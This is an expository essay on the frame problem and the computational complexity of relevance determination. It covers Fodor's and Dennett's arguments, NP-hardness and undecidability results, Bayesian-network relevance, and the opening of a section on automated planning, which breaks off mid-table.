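# The computational intractability of deciding what is relevant, and whether heuristics or scale can get around it

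## What relevance determination is and why it looked intractable

Relevance determination is the task of deciding which beliefs, facts or variables can affect the answer to a given problem. People do it whenever they plan, usually without noticing. For example, a woman who has to cross a city for a three o'clock hospital appointment knows many thousands of things, including how to spell "rhythm", the boiling point of water, who is playing in tonight's football final, and that the number 14 tram runs every ten minutes. She uses perhaps five of them to plan her trip, and she doesn't check the others one by one to confirm that she can ignore them.

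Yet almost any of the others could matter. The final becomes relevant when she remembers that the police close the bridge on match days. Even the price of copper affects her trip to the hospital, because copper is expensive this year, thieves have been stripping cable from the tram lines, and the 14 has been unreliable since March. The copper price is relevant only because of the other things she knows, so she would have left it off a list of "facts about getting around town" if she had written one beforehand.

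The difficulty of determining relevance is usually called the frame problem. In artificial intelligence, the term originally meant the problem of stating in logic what an action leaves unchanged, which logicians have largely dealt with. Philosophers then used it for the much broader problem of finding what is relevant without examining everything. This broader problem looked intractable, meaning that no computer, and no brain that works like one, could solve it in a reasonable time.

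### The frame problem in logic

John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described the original frame problem in 1969, in work on programs that would reason about actions by deduction from written formulas. Murray Shanahan illustrates it with two rules in *The Frame Problem*, his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry. Painting an object a color gives it that color, and moving an object to a place puts it there. Suppose someone paints a red object blue in the house and then moves it to the garden. Anyone would conclude that there is a blue object in the garden. But the two rules imply only that the object is in the garden, because nothing in them rules out that moving an object changes its color.

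The obvious fix is to add the missing statements, such as that moving an object doesn't change its color and that painting it doesn't change its position. These statements are now called frame axioms. They work, but there are far too many of them. Most actions leave most properties unchanged, so with M actions and N properties a programmer has to write almost M × N axioms. A household robot with 100 actions and 1,000 properties to track would need close to 100,000, nearly all of them as trivial as "opening the fridge does not change the color of the cat".

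The programmer instead wants one general rule, that a property stays as it was unless there is evidence to the contrary. Shanahan calls this by its usual name, the common sense law of inertia. Classical logic can't express it, because new premises can add conclusions but never remove any. The law of inertia has endless exceptions (someone moves the object into a pot of paint), and each new one has to cancel an earlier conclusion. Researchers therefore built "non-monotonic" logics, in which new information can cancel a conclusion. This took well over a decade and involved several embarrassing failures. The best known is the Yale shooting problem of 1987, in which the new logics, naively applied to a very simple story, gave conclusions that nobody would accept. Shanahan considers the technical problem now "more-or-less solved".

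Jerry Fodor, the philosopher who did most to broaden the problem, thought the solution relied on an unjustified assumption. The law of inertia is reasonable because most things don't change when something happens, but whether that is true depends on which things are counted. To show this, Fodor invented the "fridgeon", which is any particle that exists while his fridge is switched on. Turning off the fridge therefore changes a property of every particle in the universe. Shanahan replies, correctly, that logic can represent this concisely and without trouble, but he also grants that the law of inertia holds only for a sensible choice of objects and properties. Someone has to exclude properties like being a fridgeon. In practice the programmer does this, and so decides what is relevant before the program runs.

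### "Hamlet's problem"

The broad version entered philosophy with Daniel Dennett in 1978 and Fodor in 1983. Both asked how a creature with many beliefs can tell which to reconsider when it acts. Shanahan's illustration is a robot that makes tea. Its database includes the location of the cup, the room temperature, the date and the color of the teapot. When the robot takes the cup out of the cupboard, the cup's location changes and the teapot's doesn't, but a spoon resting in the cup would move too. A simple robot could check every entry in its database after each action, but a robot that knew as much as a person would have far more entries to check every time it turned a motor.

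The robot can update its database with little computation by changing only the entries that the action affects and leaving the rest unchanged, which the AI researcher Drew McDermott named the "sleeping dog" strategy. Shanahan thinks that a philosophical puzzle remains, which is how the robot could ever be sure that it had thought through the consequences far enough to have missed nothing important. Fodor called this "Hamlet's problem: when to stop thinking".

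If the robot is told to stop once it has considered everything relevant, it still has to know what is relevant, and Fodor held that anything could be. His model was science, where an observation from any field may turn out to bear on any theory. He called a process isotropic if nothing limits in advance what information might matter to it, and he took general human reasoning to be isotropic.

Shanahan points out that a process with access to everything need not be hopelessly slow. Given the words "banana" and "mandolin", a search engine can find every page that mentions both, out of billions, in a fraction of a second, because a good index makes lookup fast. This still leaves unexplained how anyone comes to see that bananas and mandolins, or copper prices, are worth looking up when the task is to get to a hospital.

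One question is how much computation the robot needs, and another is whether it can be sure. Shanahan insists that the deep puzzle is the second. How much these questions differ depends on the language in which the robot stores its beliefs. In propositional logic, where statements are simply true or false and combine with "and", "or" and "not", some procedure always settles what follows from what. The robot can be sure if it does enough computation, so the two questions coincide. In the richer first-order logic, which adds "all" and "some", no procedure settles every case, and a robot could compute forever and still not know. Asking whether a problem is tractable makes sense only if some procedure can solve it.

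### The argument for intractability

Put in premises, the case runs as follows.

1. To reason or plan well, a mind must bring to bear the beliefs that are relevant to the problem at hand.
2. Any belief may be relevant to any problem, given suitable other beliefs.
3. Finding the relevant beliefs takes, in general, an infeasible amount of computation.
4. Human minds nevertheless find them, quickly and mostly correctly.
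5. Human minds are computers.

People often leave the last claim unstated, but there is no puzzle without it. The five claims cannot all be true if taken at face value, and people who have worked on the problem disagree mainly about which to reject.

Fodor gave up the idea that minds are computers, at least classical ones, which manipulate symbols according to their form. He applied this conclusion only to general-purpose reasoning, which can draw on anything a person knows, and not to perception and other specialized systems, which draw on a restricted stock of information. Others still hold that minds are computers, but say they compute something easier than the general problem. Some deny that people are so good at judging relevance. Shanahan notes that people often fail to foresee a consequence of their actions even when they have all the information they need, as beginners at chess do.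 He argues that if the theory of rationality allows for limited resources, the computational theory of mind survives, and the frame problem remains only for an idealized reasoner.

Fodor objected to a related view, that human limitations put a boundary around the information a mind considers. He argued that someone still has to say where the boundary goes, which is the relevance problem again. Shanahan thinks this objection misses his own proposal, because limiting how much a mind computes does not limit what kind of information it may use. That distinction is fair, but Fodor's objection keeps some of its force, because a lack of time explains why people make mistakes but not why the few things they do consider are so often the right ones.

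Fodor's official argument against the computational mind, in *The Mind Doesn't Work That Way* (2000), is different from the argument from intractability, though the two are easy to confuse. On the classical theory, a thought has its effects because of its syntax, roughly the form of a sentence in the head, and that form is the same wherever the sentence occurs. But the thought that there will be no wind tomorrow badly complicates a plan to sail to Chicago and makes no difference to a plan to drive there. How much the thought complicates a plan varies with the plan, even though the thought's syntax stays the same, so Fodor concluded that a mind that responds to such complications cannot be running on syntax alone. Ludwig and Schneider (2008), in *Fodor’s Challenge to the Classical Computational Theory of Mind*, reconstructed this argument in ten steps and found that it defeats itself, because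 Fodor's own definitions make one of its premises false.

The argument depends on the claim that a fixed feature of a belief could only ever add the same fixed amount of complexity to every plan, and there is little reason to believe this. Adding 7 to the list 1, 2, 3 changes the largest item, while adding it to 10, 20, 30 does not, yet a trivial program that reads only numerals gets both cases right. In any case, as Ludwig and Schneider themselves stress, this is not the relevance problem. Fodor's official argument is about what syntax can determine, whereas the argument in five premises is about how long the work takes and depends on the claim about infeasible computation.

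### What "infeasible" means

In computer science, a problem is a function that assigns a correct output to each input. An algorithm solves the problem only if it gives the correct output for every input.

The standard example is satisfiability, and a small case is easy to make from the trip to the hospital. Let T stand for "she takes the tram", B for "she takes the bus", C for "she takes a cab" and E for "she leaves early". What she knows puts four conditions on these statements:

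- T or B or C (she has to ride something)
- not B, or E (the bus is slow, so it will do only if she leaves early)
- not C (she can't afford a cab)
- not E (she can't leave early)

The input is the list of conditions. The output is "yes" if some way of making the four statements true or false meets all the conditions, and "no" otherwise. Here the output is "yes". E and C must be false, so B must be false, so T must be true. This is the only one of the 16 possible combinations that works. If thieves have taken the tram cable, that adds the condition "not T", and the output changes to "no". The theft is relevant in the exact sense that it changes the answer.

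With four statements, one can try every combination. But each further statement doubles the number of combinations, so the number grows exponentially, and n statements have $2^n$. Thirty statements have about a billion combinations. A hundred have about $10^{30}$, and a computer that tried a billion a second would need some 40 trillion years to try them all. Growth is polynomial if the number of steps stays below some fixed power of the input's size, such as $n^2$ or $n^3$; for n = 100, $n^3$ is only a million. A problem is tractable if some algorithm solves it in a polynomial number of steps, and P is the class of all such problems. The philosopher Christopher Mole (2025) cautions in *Computational Complexity* that the definition does not require the power to be small. An algorithm that takes $n^{50}$ steps counts as tractable, though it would be useless on any but very small inputs.

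NP is the class of problems whose proposed solutions are quick to check, whether or not they are quick to find. Satisfiability is in NP because one can quickly check whether a given combination of trues and falses meets every condition. Mole compares this to a jigsaw puzzle, which may take days to put together but only a glance to verify. NP stands for "nondeterministic polynomial", not "non-polynomial", and every problem in P is also in NP.

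A reduction compares the difficulty of two problems by quickly translating one into the other. For example, the problem of whether a map can be colored with three colors so that no two neighbors share a color can be translated into satisfiability. Each territory gets three statements, that it is red, that it is green and that it is blue, and a condition that at least one of them is true. Each border gets three conditions, that the neighbors aren't both red, aren't both green and aren't both blue. A map with 10 territories and 20 borders turns into 30 statements and 70 conditions, and the conditions are satisfiable exactly when the map is colorable. Any fast method for satisfiability would therefore also be a fast method for coloring maps, so satisfiability is at least as hard as map coloring. To show that a new problem is hard, one has to translate a hard problem *into* it.

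In the early 1970s Stephen Cook and Leonid Levin independently discovered that some problems in NP, such as satisfiability, have the property that every other problem in NP translates into them. A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP translates into it, and NP-complete if it also belongs to NP. Tens of thousands of problems are known to be NP-complete, and a tractable method for any one of them would give tractable methods for all. Researchers have proved that several exact formulations of relevance determination are NP-hard or worse.

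"Worse" usually means PSPACE, the class of problems that an algorithm can solve with memory limited to a fixed power of the input's size, however long it takes. PSPACE includes all of NP, since an algorithm can try the combinations one at a time, reusing the same memory. The hardest problems in PSPACE are called PSPACE-complete, and computer scientists believe they are harder than the NP-complete ones.

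All these classes concern the worst case, the hardest input of a given size. Theorists use the worst case because a few inputs of any problem can be made easy by storing their answers in a table, which shows nothing about how hard the problem is in general. But this convention limits what a hardness proof implies for minds. Mole gives the example of Tetris, where researchers have shown that optimal play is hard by translating NP-hard logic problems into sequences of falling blocks. Nobody playing Tetris meets those sequences, and the proof does not establish how hard near-optimal play is on the random sequences that people do meet.

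The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow remarks in *Does Programming Help You Understand Complexity?* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that algorithms for satisfiability itself have become so good that one now has to look for inputs that defeat them. He compares this to taking his daughter to a snowy parking lot to teach her to handle a skid. She drove fast and braked hard, but the car just stopped because it had anti-lock brakes.

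Two of the five premises differ in scope. One is that the computation is infeasible "in general", and the other is that people "mostly" succeed. An NP-hardness proof applies to a mind or machine that would be right about relevance on every possible input, and people are nothing like that. How much of the puzzle remains depends on how often people encounter the hard inputs, and as Mole observes, we rarely know how lucky someone would have to be to avoid them.

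The proofs are also about Turing machines, which are simple abstract computers. Applying them to brains requires assuming that no physical system of human scale is exponentially faster than a Turing machine. The only likely exceptions come from quantum mechanics. Mole judges the assumption safe for brains because they are too large and too warm for quantum effects to provide such a speedup.

### Whether P equals NP

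There is one more assumption underneath, and it is the big one. That a problem is NP-hard rules out a tractable exact method only if P and NP are different classes. If they were the same, every quickly checkable problem would be tractable, and NP-hardness would be no obstacle to anything. (The PSPACE results need slightly less: it is enough that P differs from PSPACE, which would follow if P differs from NP. Nobody has proved that either.)

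Whether P equals NP was still an open question on December 3, 2026, Konstantin Kakaes reported that day in Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*. In late November, Anthropic and OpenAI had published, within hours of each other, computer-checked proofs that VP and VNP, two algebraic relatives of P and NP, are different. Many experts regarded this as a preliminary to a proof that P ≠ NP. Scott Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, put his confidence that P ≠ NP at 96%, up from 95% before the proofs. Fortnow also believes that P ≠ NP, but wrote in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) that there are no good approaches to a proof and that he does not expect to live to see one.

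Aaronson's figure was 97% until October, when a stronger conjecture, the exponential time hypothesis, was refuted. The hypothesis was that 3-SAT, the version of satisfiability in which each condition joins three statements or their negations with "or", requires time $2^{cn}$ for some constant c above zero. Much of the older literature on hard problems relies on it. OpenAI and Anthropic both published refutations. *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, 2026) uses a core algorithm that an internal Claude model found without human input. *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) reports that Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass had an elementary 18-page proof a month later.

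This changes little for relevance determination. In Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), Fortnow gives the running time that OpenAI proved as roughly $2^{O(n \log\log n/\sqrt{\log n})}$. This grows more slowly than any $2^{cn}$ but still faster than any polynomial, so satisfiability is no more tractable than it was. The algorithm doesn't help in practice either. Stefan Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that it amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses, which covers every input that could fit into any computer. Proofs of NP-hardness never depended on the exponential time hypothesis, but one can no longer justifiably say that satisfiability, or anything whose hardness derives from it, is known or even believed to take fully exponential time.

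Even settling P versus NP might not solve the puzzle about minds. Fortnow points out that P could equal NP through an algorithm too slow to use. Relevance determination would then be tractable in theory, but nobody would plan any better. P and NP could also differ, as nearly everyone expects, while satisfiability solvers and neural networks still do well on the problems people care about.

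## Proofs that deciding relevance is hard in general

The argument for intractability depends mainly on the premise that finding the relevant beliefs takes an infeasible amount of computation. Fodor and Dennett made this premise plausible, but neither proved it. A proof needs an exactly defined problem, and "what is relevant here?" is too vague. Of the several reasonable ways to define it exactly, some give an easy problem and most give one that is NP-hard or worse. Two authors hold that the most realistic version has no algorithm.

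### Kwisthout's proof

*Relevancy in Problem Solving* (Kwisthout, 2012) gives the simplest proof. Kwisthout imagines standing outside King's Cross station in London and wanting to get to Trafalgar Square. The situation has an enormous number of properties, such as a yellow car passing, rain in Uganda, and slightly more radiation than yesterday arriving from the Pleiades star cluster. He treats each property as a dimension along which the world can vary. The task is to find the smallest set of dimensions that determines whether a given state of the world is a solution.

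To find out how hard this is, he takes the simplest case, in which every property is either true or false and a logical formula determines the outcome. A variable is relevant to the formula if, for at least one setting of the other variables, flipping it changes the formula's truth value. Otherwise, the variable is redundant.

A variable can occur in a formula and still be redundant. *Propositional Independence* (Lang, Liberatore and Marquis 2011, first published in 2003) gives the example "a and not b and (a or c)". Here c makes no difference, because "a or c" is true whenever a is true, and the whole formula is false whenever a is false. Deciding whether a variable makes a difference is hard, even though checking whether it occurs takes only one pass through the formula.

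Kwisthout proves this with a reduction from satisfiability. Take any formula ψ, choose a variable x that does not occur in it, and form

$$\varphi = \psi \text{ AND } x.$$

Let φ be the formula "ψ AND x". If x is false, φ is false whatever the other variables are. If x is true, φ has the same truth value as ψ. Flipping x therefore changes φ in exactly those settings of the other variables that make ψ true, so x is relevant to φ exactly when ψ is satisfiable. Adding "AND x" to a formula takes almost no time, so any fast test for relevance would also be a fast test for satisfiability.

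As a small example, let ψ be (a or b)(not a or b)(not b), where all three conditions must hold. For each setting of a and b, the table gives a condition of ψ that fails. A second formula replaces the last condition with (not a or not b).

| a | b | Fails in the original ψ | Fails in the changed ψ |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | not b | not a or not b |
| true | false | not a or b | not a or b |
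| false | true | not b | nothing |
| false | false | a or b | a or b |

No setting of the variables satisfies every condition of the original ψ, so "ψ AND x" is always false and x is irrelevant. The changed ψ is true when a is false and b is true. In that setting, "ψ AND x" has the same truth value as x, so x is relevant.

A change to a condition that doesn't mention x made x relevant, so studying x more closely would not have helped. The same was true of the copper price in the hospital trip example. That example also illustrates the reduction. Whether the clinic is open this afternoon matters only if the woman has some way of getting there, so to decide whether it matters, she first has to solve her whole transport problem.

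Lang and colleagues had already used this reduction in their proof, with a variable they named "new". They also point out that adding a belief can make an irrelevant variable relevant or a relevant one irrelevant, so earlier judgments of relevance may need revising each time a belief is added.

Lang and colleagues note something odd about the result, too. People usually want to know what is relevant so that they can ignore the rest and reason faster. But testing every variable means solving many hard problems in order to make a single hard problem easier. It can still pay, for instance if one is going to ask many questions of the same stock of knowledge, or if the particular tests happen to be easy. (The tests in the table are easy at any size, because no condition joins more than two statements.)

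Relevance is easier to prove than irrelevance. To prove that a variable is relevant, one can give a single setting of the other variables and evaluate the formula twice, once with the variable true and once with it false. This puts the problem in NP, and together with the reduction it makes the problem NP-complete. Similarly, the story about the thieves and the tram cable is enough to show that the copper price can affect the trip, but showing that the spelling of "rhythm" can't affect it requires ruling out every possible story. Deciding that a variable is redundant is co-NP-complete, which means that it is among the hardest problems whose "no" answers are quick to check. Most complexity theorists believe that the "yes" answers to these problems have no short proofs in general. A robot that has to be sure it has missed nothing needs these harder proofs of irrelevance.

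Kwisthout also notes that two values per dimension are enough for the proof, so the difficulty doesn't come from describing the world in too much detail.

A fair objection to the definition is that it counts a variable as relevant if it would matter in even one possible circumstance, and by that standard a great deal is relevant to getting to Trafalgar Square. Someone given the exact set of relevant dimensions, without having to compute it, might still find that it contained nearly everything. A traveler would rather know what matters in the circumstances she is likely to meet, and the proof has much less bearing on that.

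### What the proof leaves easy

Testing whether x is relevant is trivial when the values of all the other variables are known, since we need only evaluate the formula with x true and with x false and compare the results. The problem is hard only because x counts as relevant if it changes the result under at least one setting of the other variables, and there are $2^{n-1}$ possible settings.

It is also easy to estimate how *often* a variable matters. Let f be the function that gives the outcome, let s be a setting of all the variables chosen at random, and let $s^{(i)}$ be the same setting with variable i flipped. The quantity to estimate, usually called the influence of variable i, is

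$$\Pr\big[f(s) \neq f(s^{(i)})\big].$$

One picks random settings, flips variable i in each, and counts how often the outcome changes. A standard bound, Hoeffding's inequality, gives the number of samples that guarantees an error of at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ:

$$n \geq \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}.$$

For an error of 0.01 and 95% confidence, this is ln(40)/0.0002, or about 18,445 samples. Each sample takes two evaluations of f. The number of samples does not depend on the number of variables, although each evaluation takes longer when there are more variables.

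In Kwisthout's construction, x matters in exactly the settings that satisfy ψ, so its influence is the fraction of settings that satisfy ψ. For the changed ψ in the table, this is one in four, and sampling would quickly show that x matters. But if ψ has 100 variables and a single satisfying setting, the influence of x is $2^{-100}$, or about $10^{-30}$. A computer that had sampled a billion settings a second since the Big Bang would almost certainly not have found a setting in which x matters. Its estimate of zero influence would be extremely accurate, but it would be no evidence about whether x is relevant in Kwisthout's sense.

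The less often a variable matters, the more samples it takes to detect. If it matters in a fraction p of cases (its influence), about 3/p samples give a 95% chance of seeing at least one such case. That is about 30 samples for a variable that matters one time in ten, and about three million for one that matters one time in a million.

It is usually sensible to ignore such variables. A planner that overlooks a variable that matters once in $10^{30}$ cases loses almost nothing, provided that its cases are random and no single case is catastrophic. But real situations are not uniformly random settings of variables, so a condition that is rare among all settings may be common on match days. Other variables rarely matter but are decisive when they do, and these remain hard to identify. A five-minute delay on one trip in ten loses a traveler half a minute per trip on average. An accident that happens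 on one trip in 100,000 and keeps her in bed for two months loses her more time on average, but she would need to sample about 300,000 trips to have a good chance of seeing one.

Kwisthout offers a related explanation of why people find some problems easy to simplify and others not. He supposes that people use experience and hints to give a property an "expected relevancy" between 0 and 1, and leave out the properties that score low. Getting to a hotel is easy to simplify because only a few properties score high. "Make X love me" is hard to simplify because many properties score high and it is difficult to say whether many others do.

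Low relevance scores can be wrong. One of Kwisthout's examples is a checkerboard with two opposite corner squares removed. Dominoes can't cover the remaining 62 squares, because the two corners have the same color, which leaves 32 squares of one color and 30 of the other, and each domino covers one of each. Color is irrelevant to almost every other question about fitting objects onto a board. Kwisthout retells the case of a graduate student in chemical engineering who spent 18 hours on the puzzle and filled over 60 pages of a notebook without noticing that color was the key.

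Kwisthout presents expected relevancy as a description of what people do, not as a method. He warns that calculating it for every possible dimension would bring back the frame problem "in disguise". He also had no formal results on approximate or randomized ways of finding the relevant dimensions. Sampling only partly fills that gap, because it finds the variables that often matter but can't prove that the others never do.

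### Relevance to an explanation

Much reasoning about relevance goes from an observation to its possible explanations, which logicians call abduction. Suppose a woman notices that the number 14 tram hasn't come for forty minutes, although the buses are running. She has three hypotheses: thieves have stolen the cable, the city's drivers are on strike, and her neighbor has bought a cat. She knows that trams can't run without the cable, and that a strike stops both trams and buses.

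An explanation is a set of hypotheses that is consistent with what she knows and, together with it, implies the observation. The strike is inconsistent with what she knows about the buses, so it can't be part of an explanation. The stolen cable explains the missing tram, but by this definition the cable and the cat together also explain it. One therefore normally asks for a minimal explanation, which stops being an explanation if any hypothesis is removed. A hypothesis is relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal explanation, so the cable is relevant, and the strike and the cat are not.

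*The Complexity of Logic-Based Abduction* (Eiter and Gottlob, 1995) proves that deciding whether a hypothesis is relevant is $\Sigma_2^p$-complete when the knowledge consists of arbitrary propositional formulas, with or without the minimality requirement. The class $\Sigma_2^p$ lies between NP and PSPACE. It contains the problems that an NP search could solve if it could also call, at every step, a perfect satisfiability solver that answers instantly. Computer scientists believe that the hardest problems in this class are harder than any problem in NP.

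A version of the "AND x" step shows where the extra difficulty comes from. The standard hard problem for $\Sigma_2^p$ concerns a formula Φ with two groups of variables, a and b. The task is to decide whether some setting of the a-variables makes Φ true whatever values the b-variables take. To translate this into abduction, let the hypotheses be "a₁ is true", "a₁ is false" and so on for all the a-variables, and add one more hypothesis, h. The only thing known is that an alarm rings if Φ and h both hold, and the observation is that it is ringing. A set of hypotheses implies the alarm only if it contains h and fixes the a-variables so that Φ is guaranteed. So h is relevant exactly when some setting of the a-variables guarantees Φ.

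In Kwisthout's problem, one correct guess is enough to show that a variable matters, and checking the guess is quick. Here a guess is a set of hypotheses, and checking it is itself a hard problem, because one has to show that the observation follows in every case the hypotheses leave open. A reasoner with an instant satisfiability solver could check each set instantly, but would still have exponentially many sets to consider.

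### Relevance in Bayesian networks

Most of what people know is uncertain, and the usual formal tool for representing uncertain knowledge is the Bayesian network, a diagram with a node for each variable and arrows that typically run from causes to effects. Each node has a table that gives its probabilities for every combination of values of the nodes with arrows into it. One variable is relevant to another, given some evidence, if learning its value would change the other's probability.

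The trip to the hospital gives a small network:

$$\text{match} \to \text{bridge closed} \to \text{late} \leftarrow \text{tram fails} \leftarrow \text{cable stolen} \leftarrow \text{copper price}$$

If nothing else is known, the copper price is irrelevant to whether there is a match today. But suppose the woman's sister is waiting at the clinic and knows only that the woman is late. The copper price is now relevant, because if the sister learns that copper is cheap, cable theft becomes a less likely reason for the delay, and a closed bridge, and therefore a match, becomes more likely. If she also learns whether the bridge was closed, the copper price becomes irrelevant again, because she can then learn nothing more about the match from facts about the trams.

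These judgments follow from two rules about paths in the diagram. Where two arrows meet head to head, as at "late", the path is open only if the evidence includes that node or something downstream of it. At any other node, the path is open only if the evidence does not include that node. If no open path connects two variables, they are irrelevant to each other. This test is called d-separation. *d-Separation* (Geiger, Verma and Pearl, 2013; first published in 1989) turns the test into an algorithm that searches outward from a variable, follows only open paths and marks everything it reaches. The running time is proportional to the number of arrows, so a network with a million arrows takes a few million steps.

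In this network, relevance shifts with every new piece of evidence, much as Fodor described, yet keeping track of it takes very little computation. Relevance can therefore depend on what else one knows and still be tractable to determine. The network is fast to search because someone has already drawn an arrow from each thing to whatever it directly affects.

Geiger and colleagues prove that d-separation finds every irrelevance that follows from the arrows alone, whatever the probabilities are, but it can't find one that depends on the particular probabilities. If repair crews always replace stolen cable before the first tram, thefts make no difference to the trams, but the arrow is still there. Like the quick check of whether a variable occurs in a formula, the test never excludes a variable that matters, but it may keep many that don't.

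Finding the rest of the irrelevant variables requires calculating with the probabilities, which is called inference. Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that exact inference is NP-hard. It is hard because a network can encode satisfiability, as Huggins explains in *Complexity of Inference in Bayesian Networks* (2013). The network has a fair coin for each variable of ψ and a node for each condition, which is true exactly when the coins meet that condition. Further nodes combine the condition nodes with "and", two at a time so that the tables stay small. The final node has a probability greater than zero of being true exactly when ψ is satisfiable.

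Now we add a coin for x and a node for "ψ AND x". If x is false, that node is certainly false. If x is true, it has the same probability as ψ. So x is probabilistically relevant to the node exactly when ψ is satisfiable, and Kwisthout's reduction works here as well. The network has an arrow from x to the node whether or not ψ is satisfiable, so we can't use d-separation to distinguish the two cases.

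One might hope that approximate probabilities would be easier to get, and without evidence they are. The 18,445 samples from before will estimate the probability of any node to within 0.01. With evidence this breaks down, as a small construction shows. Toss one more coin, w. Let the evidence node E be true in two cases: if w is heads and ψ is true, or if w is tails and every coin in ψ is heads. If k settings satisfy ψ, then

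$$\Pr[w \text{ is heads} \mid E] = \frac{k}{k+1}.$$

This is 0 if ψ is unsatisfiable and at least ½ if it is satisfiable. (For the two formulas in the table it is 0 and ½.) Any method with a guaranteed error below 0.2 would therefore decide satisfiability. Sampling fails because E is almost never true, so with 100 variables and only a few solutions, one would discard almost every sample.

Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved in 1993 that approximating a probability given evidence is NP-hard, whether one measures the error in absolute terms or as a proportion of the true probability. According to Huggins, a randomized algorithm could compute such an approximation quickly only if every problem in NP had a fast randomized algorithm, which complexity theorists don't expect. Dan Roth later showed that limiting the proportional error is as hard as counting the solutions of a formula, which is probably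 much harder than finding one.

Dagum and Luby (1997) state in *An Optimal Approximation Algorithm for Bayesian-Inference* that approximation "in any sense" is NP-hard even with one piece of evidence. This holds for networks whose conditional probabilities can be arbitrarily close to zero, and they give a fast randomized algorithm for networks without such extremes. Extreme probabilities make it possible to build logical conditions into a network, as the construction with E does. They also allow a variable that almost never matters to completely determine the result in the rare cases when it does.

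Later work combines explanation with probability to find which unobserved variables could change the most probable explanation of the evidence. *Speeding up approximate MAP by applying domain knowledge about relevant variables* (2024) uses Kwisthout's "intrinsic relevance". A variable's intrinsic relevance is the fraction of settings of the other unobserved variables in which the best explanation depends on its value. This is the counterpart of influence for explanations, and it too is low for variables that matter in few settings but are decisive in those. *Motivating explanations in Bayesian networks using MAP-independence* (2022) studies the all-or-nothing version, in which the task is to find the smallest set of variables that the best explanation depends on.

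Deciding which facts and actions matter to a plan is a further problem, and a harder one in the worst case.

### Is the frame problem undecidable?

Every problem so far can be solved by an algorithm, even if it is hopelessly slow. A problem is undecidable if no algorithm gives the correct answer on every input, however long it runs. The standard example is the halting problem, which is to decide whether a given program will ever stop on a given input. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no algorithm can do this for all programs.

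Dietrich and Fields (2020), in *Equivalence of the Frame and Halting Problems*, claim that the frame problem, too, is undecidable if the world is open. They grant that in a closed world, with finitely many objects and properties, an agent can solve it by checking them all, and the only issue is speed. Their open world is an environment larger than the agent in it. The agent has a finite memory and observes only part of the environment, but the part it never sees affects what it will observe next. They define solving the frame problem as predicting the agent's own next state, and they allow the agent to know its own program completely.

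Their first result is that a finite agent can't represent the whole of an environment larger than itself. This is true, so no such agent can guarantee that it has foreseen every side effect. They then infer undecidability from this, which doesn't follow.

To prove the frame problem undecidable, one has to translate the halting problem into it. For every program, there must be an environment in which some action has a certain effect exactly if the program stops. Dietrich and Fields give no such translation. They argue that, since no algorithm solves the halting problem, an agent can't deduce that its next state isn't a halting state, even if it knows the complete current state of everything. This doesn't follow, because the halting problem is about whether a program will *ever* stop, and one can find out whether it stops at the next step by running it for one step.

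Finite memory further weakens the argument. A machine with b bits of memory, running without outside input, has at most $2^b$ states. If it runs for more steps than that without stopping, it has returned to an earlier state and will loop forever. An algorithm can therefore decide even whether such a machine will ever stop, though for any realistic value of b it would take far too long.

The argument in the other direction, from the frame problem to the halting problem, is that an agent can't deduce the state of the hidden environment, so it can't work out whether the system made up of itself and its environment halts. This treats missing information as undecidability, which is a mistake. If someone hides a coin under a cup, nobody else can deduce which side is up, even with a computer. Yet the problem "given a description of the coin, say which side is up" is trivial. Undecidability concerns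 problems in which the algorithm receives the whole input, and an agent that can't see part of the world hasn't received it.

Comparable problems arise in physics. *Undecidable problems in quantum field theory* (2022) shows, among other results, that no algorithm can decide for every theory in a certain infinite class whether it breaks a property called supersymmetry, even though each theory is written out completely. The answer depends on whether certain equations have solutions in whole numbers, which is known to be undecidable by a reduction from the halting problem.

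One can prove something similar about relevance, but with different assumptions. Suppose the environment contains a computer with unlimited memory, and the action is to press its start button. Deciding whether this will ever turn on the "finished" light is the halting problem. Alternatively, let ψ in Kwisthout's reduction be a sentence of first-order logic. Then x is relevant to "ψ AND x" exactly when ψ is satisfiable, and no algorithm can decide that for every first-order sentence. The first problem is undecidable because the computer's memory and running time are unlimited, and the second because there is no limit on the size of the situations a sentence can describe. Neither result depends on the agent having a restricted view.

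Dietrich and Fields give a second argument, based on Rice's theorem, which implies that no algorithm can tell for every program whether it computes a particular function. They identify the frame problem with deciding whether a given program correctly lists everything an action changes, which is undecidable by Rice's theorem. But a robot only needs one program that lists the changes correctly, and the theorem doesn't rule out such a program. No algorithm can tell for every program whether it adds numbers correctly either, yet programmers write programs that add and can prove that those particular programs work.

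The argument from Rice's theorem works only if the frame problem has a solution. The theorem covers only properties that some programs have and others lack. If no program solved the frame problem, the question "does this program solve it?" would be decidable, because the answer would always be "no".

Dietrich and Fields mention climate change, antibiotic resistance and Covid-19 as failures to anticipate side effects. It is quite plausible that people who can observe only part of the world will keep being surprised in this way, and more computation can't replace a missing observation. This limit on information is separate from the NP-hardness results, where the reasoner has all the information and the difficulty is in using it.

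Nobody else seems to have published a reply to the claim. Fields returned to it with James Glazebrook in *Separability, Contextuality, and the Quantum Frame Problem* (2023). They argue from the halting problem in a single sentence that if it is undecidable whether an arbitrary algorithm halts, then it is undecidable whether an arbitrary agent's solution to the frame problem halts. This is again about recognizing which agents solve the problem. Many particular algorithms provably halt, and an agent needs only one that works.

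Most of Fields and Glazebrook's paper is about a quantum version of the problem, which asks whether an action changes the environment's entanglement entropy, a measure of how strongly its parts are linked in the quantum sense. They argue that no finite agent can measure this quantity from inside, and conclude that the problem is undecidable even for a Turing machine with arbitrarily large memory. But a Turing machine with a full description of a finite environment before and after the action could calculate both entropies to any required precision without measuring anything.

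## Relevance in automated planning

Automated planning is the branch of AI that develops planners, which are programs that find a sequence of actions to reach a goal. A planner works on a planning task, which consists of facts, actions, a starting state and a goal. Each action has preconditions, which are facts that must be true before the action can happen, and effects, which are facts it makes true or false. A plan is a sequence of actions that leads from the starting state to the goal, where each action's preconditions are true when it happens.

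The trip to the hospital is a small planning task. The woman starts at home with a tram pass and a bank card, and her goal is to be at the clinic.

| Action | Preconditions | Makes true | Makes false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk to the stop | at home | at the stop | at home |
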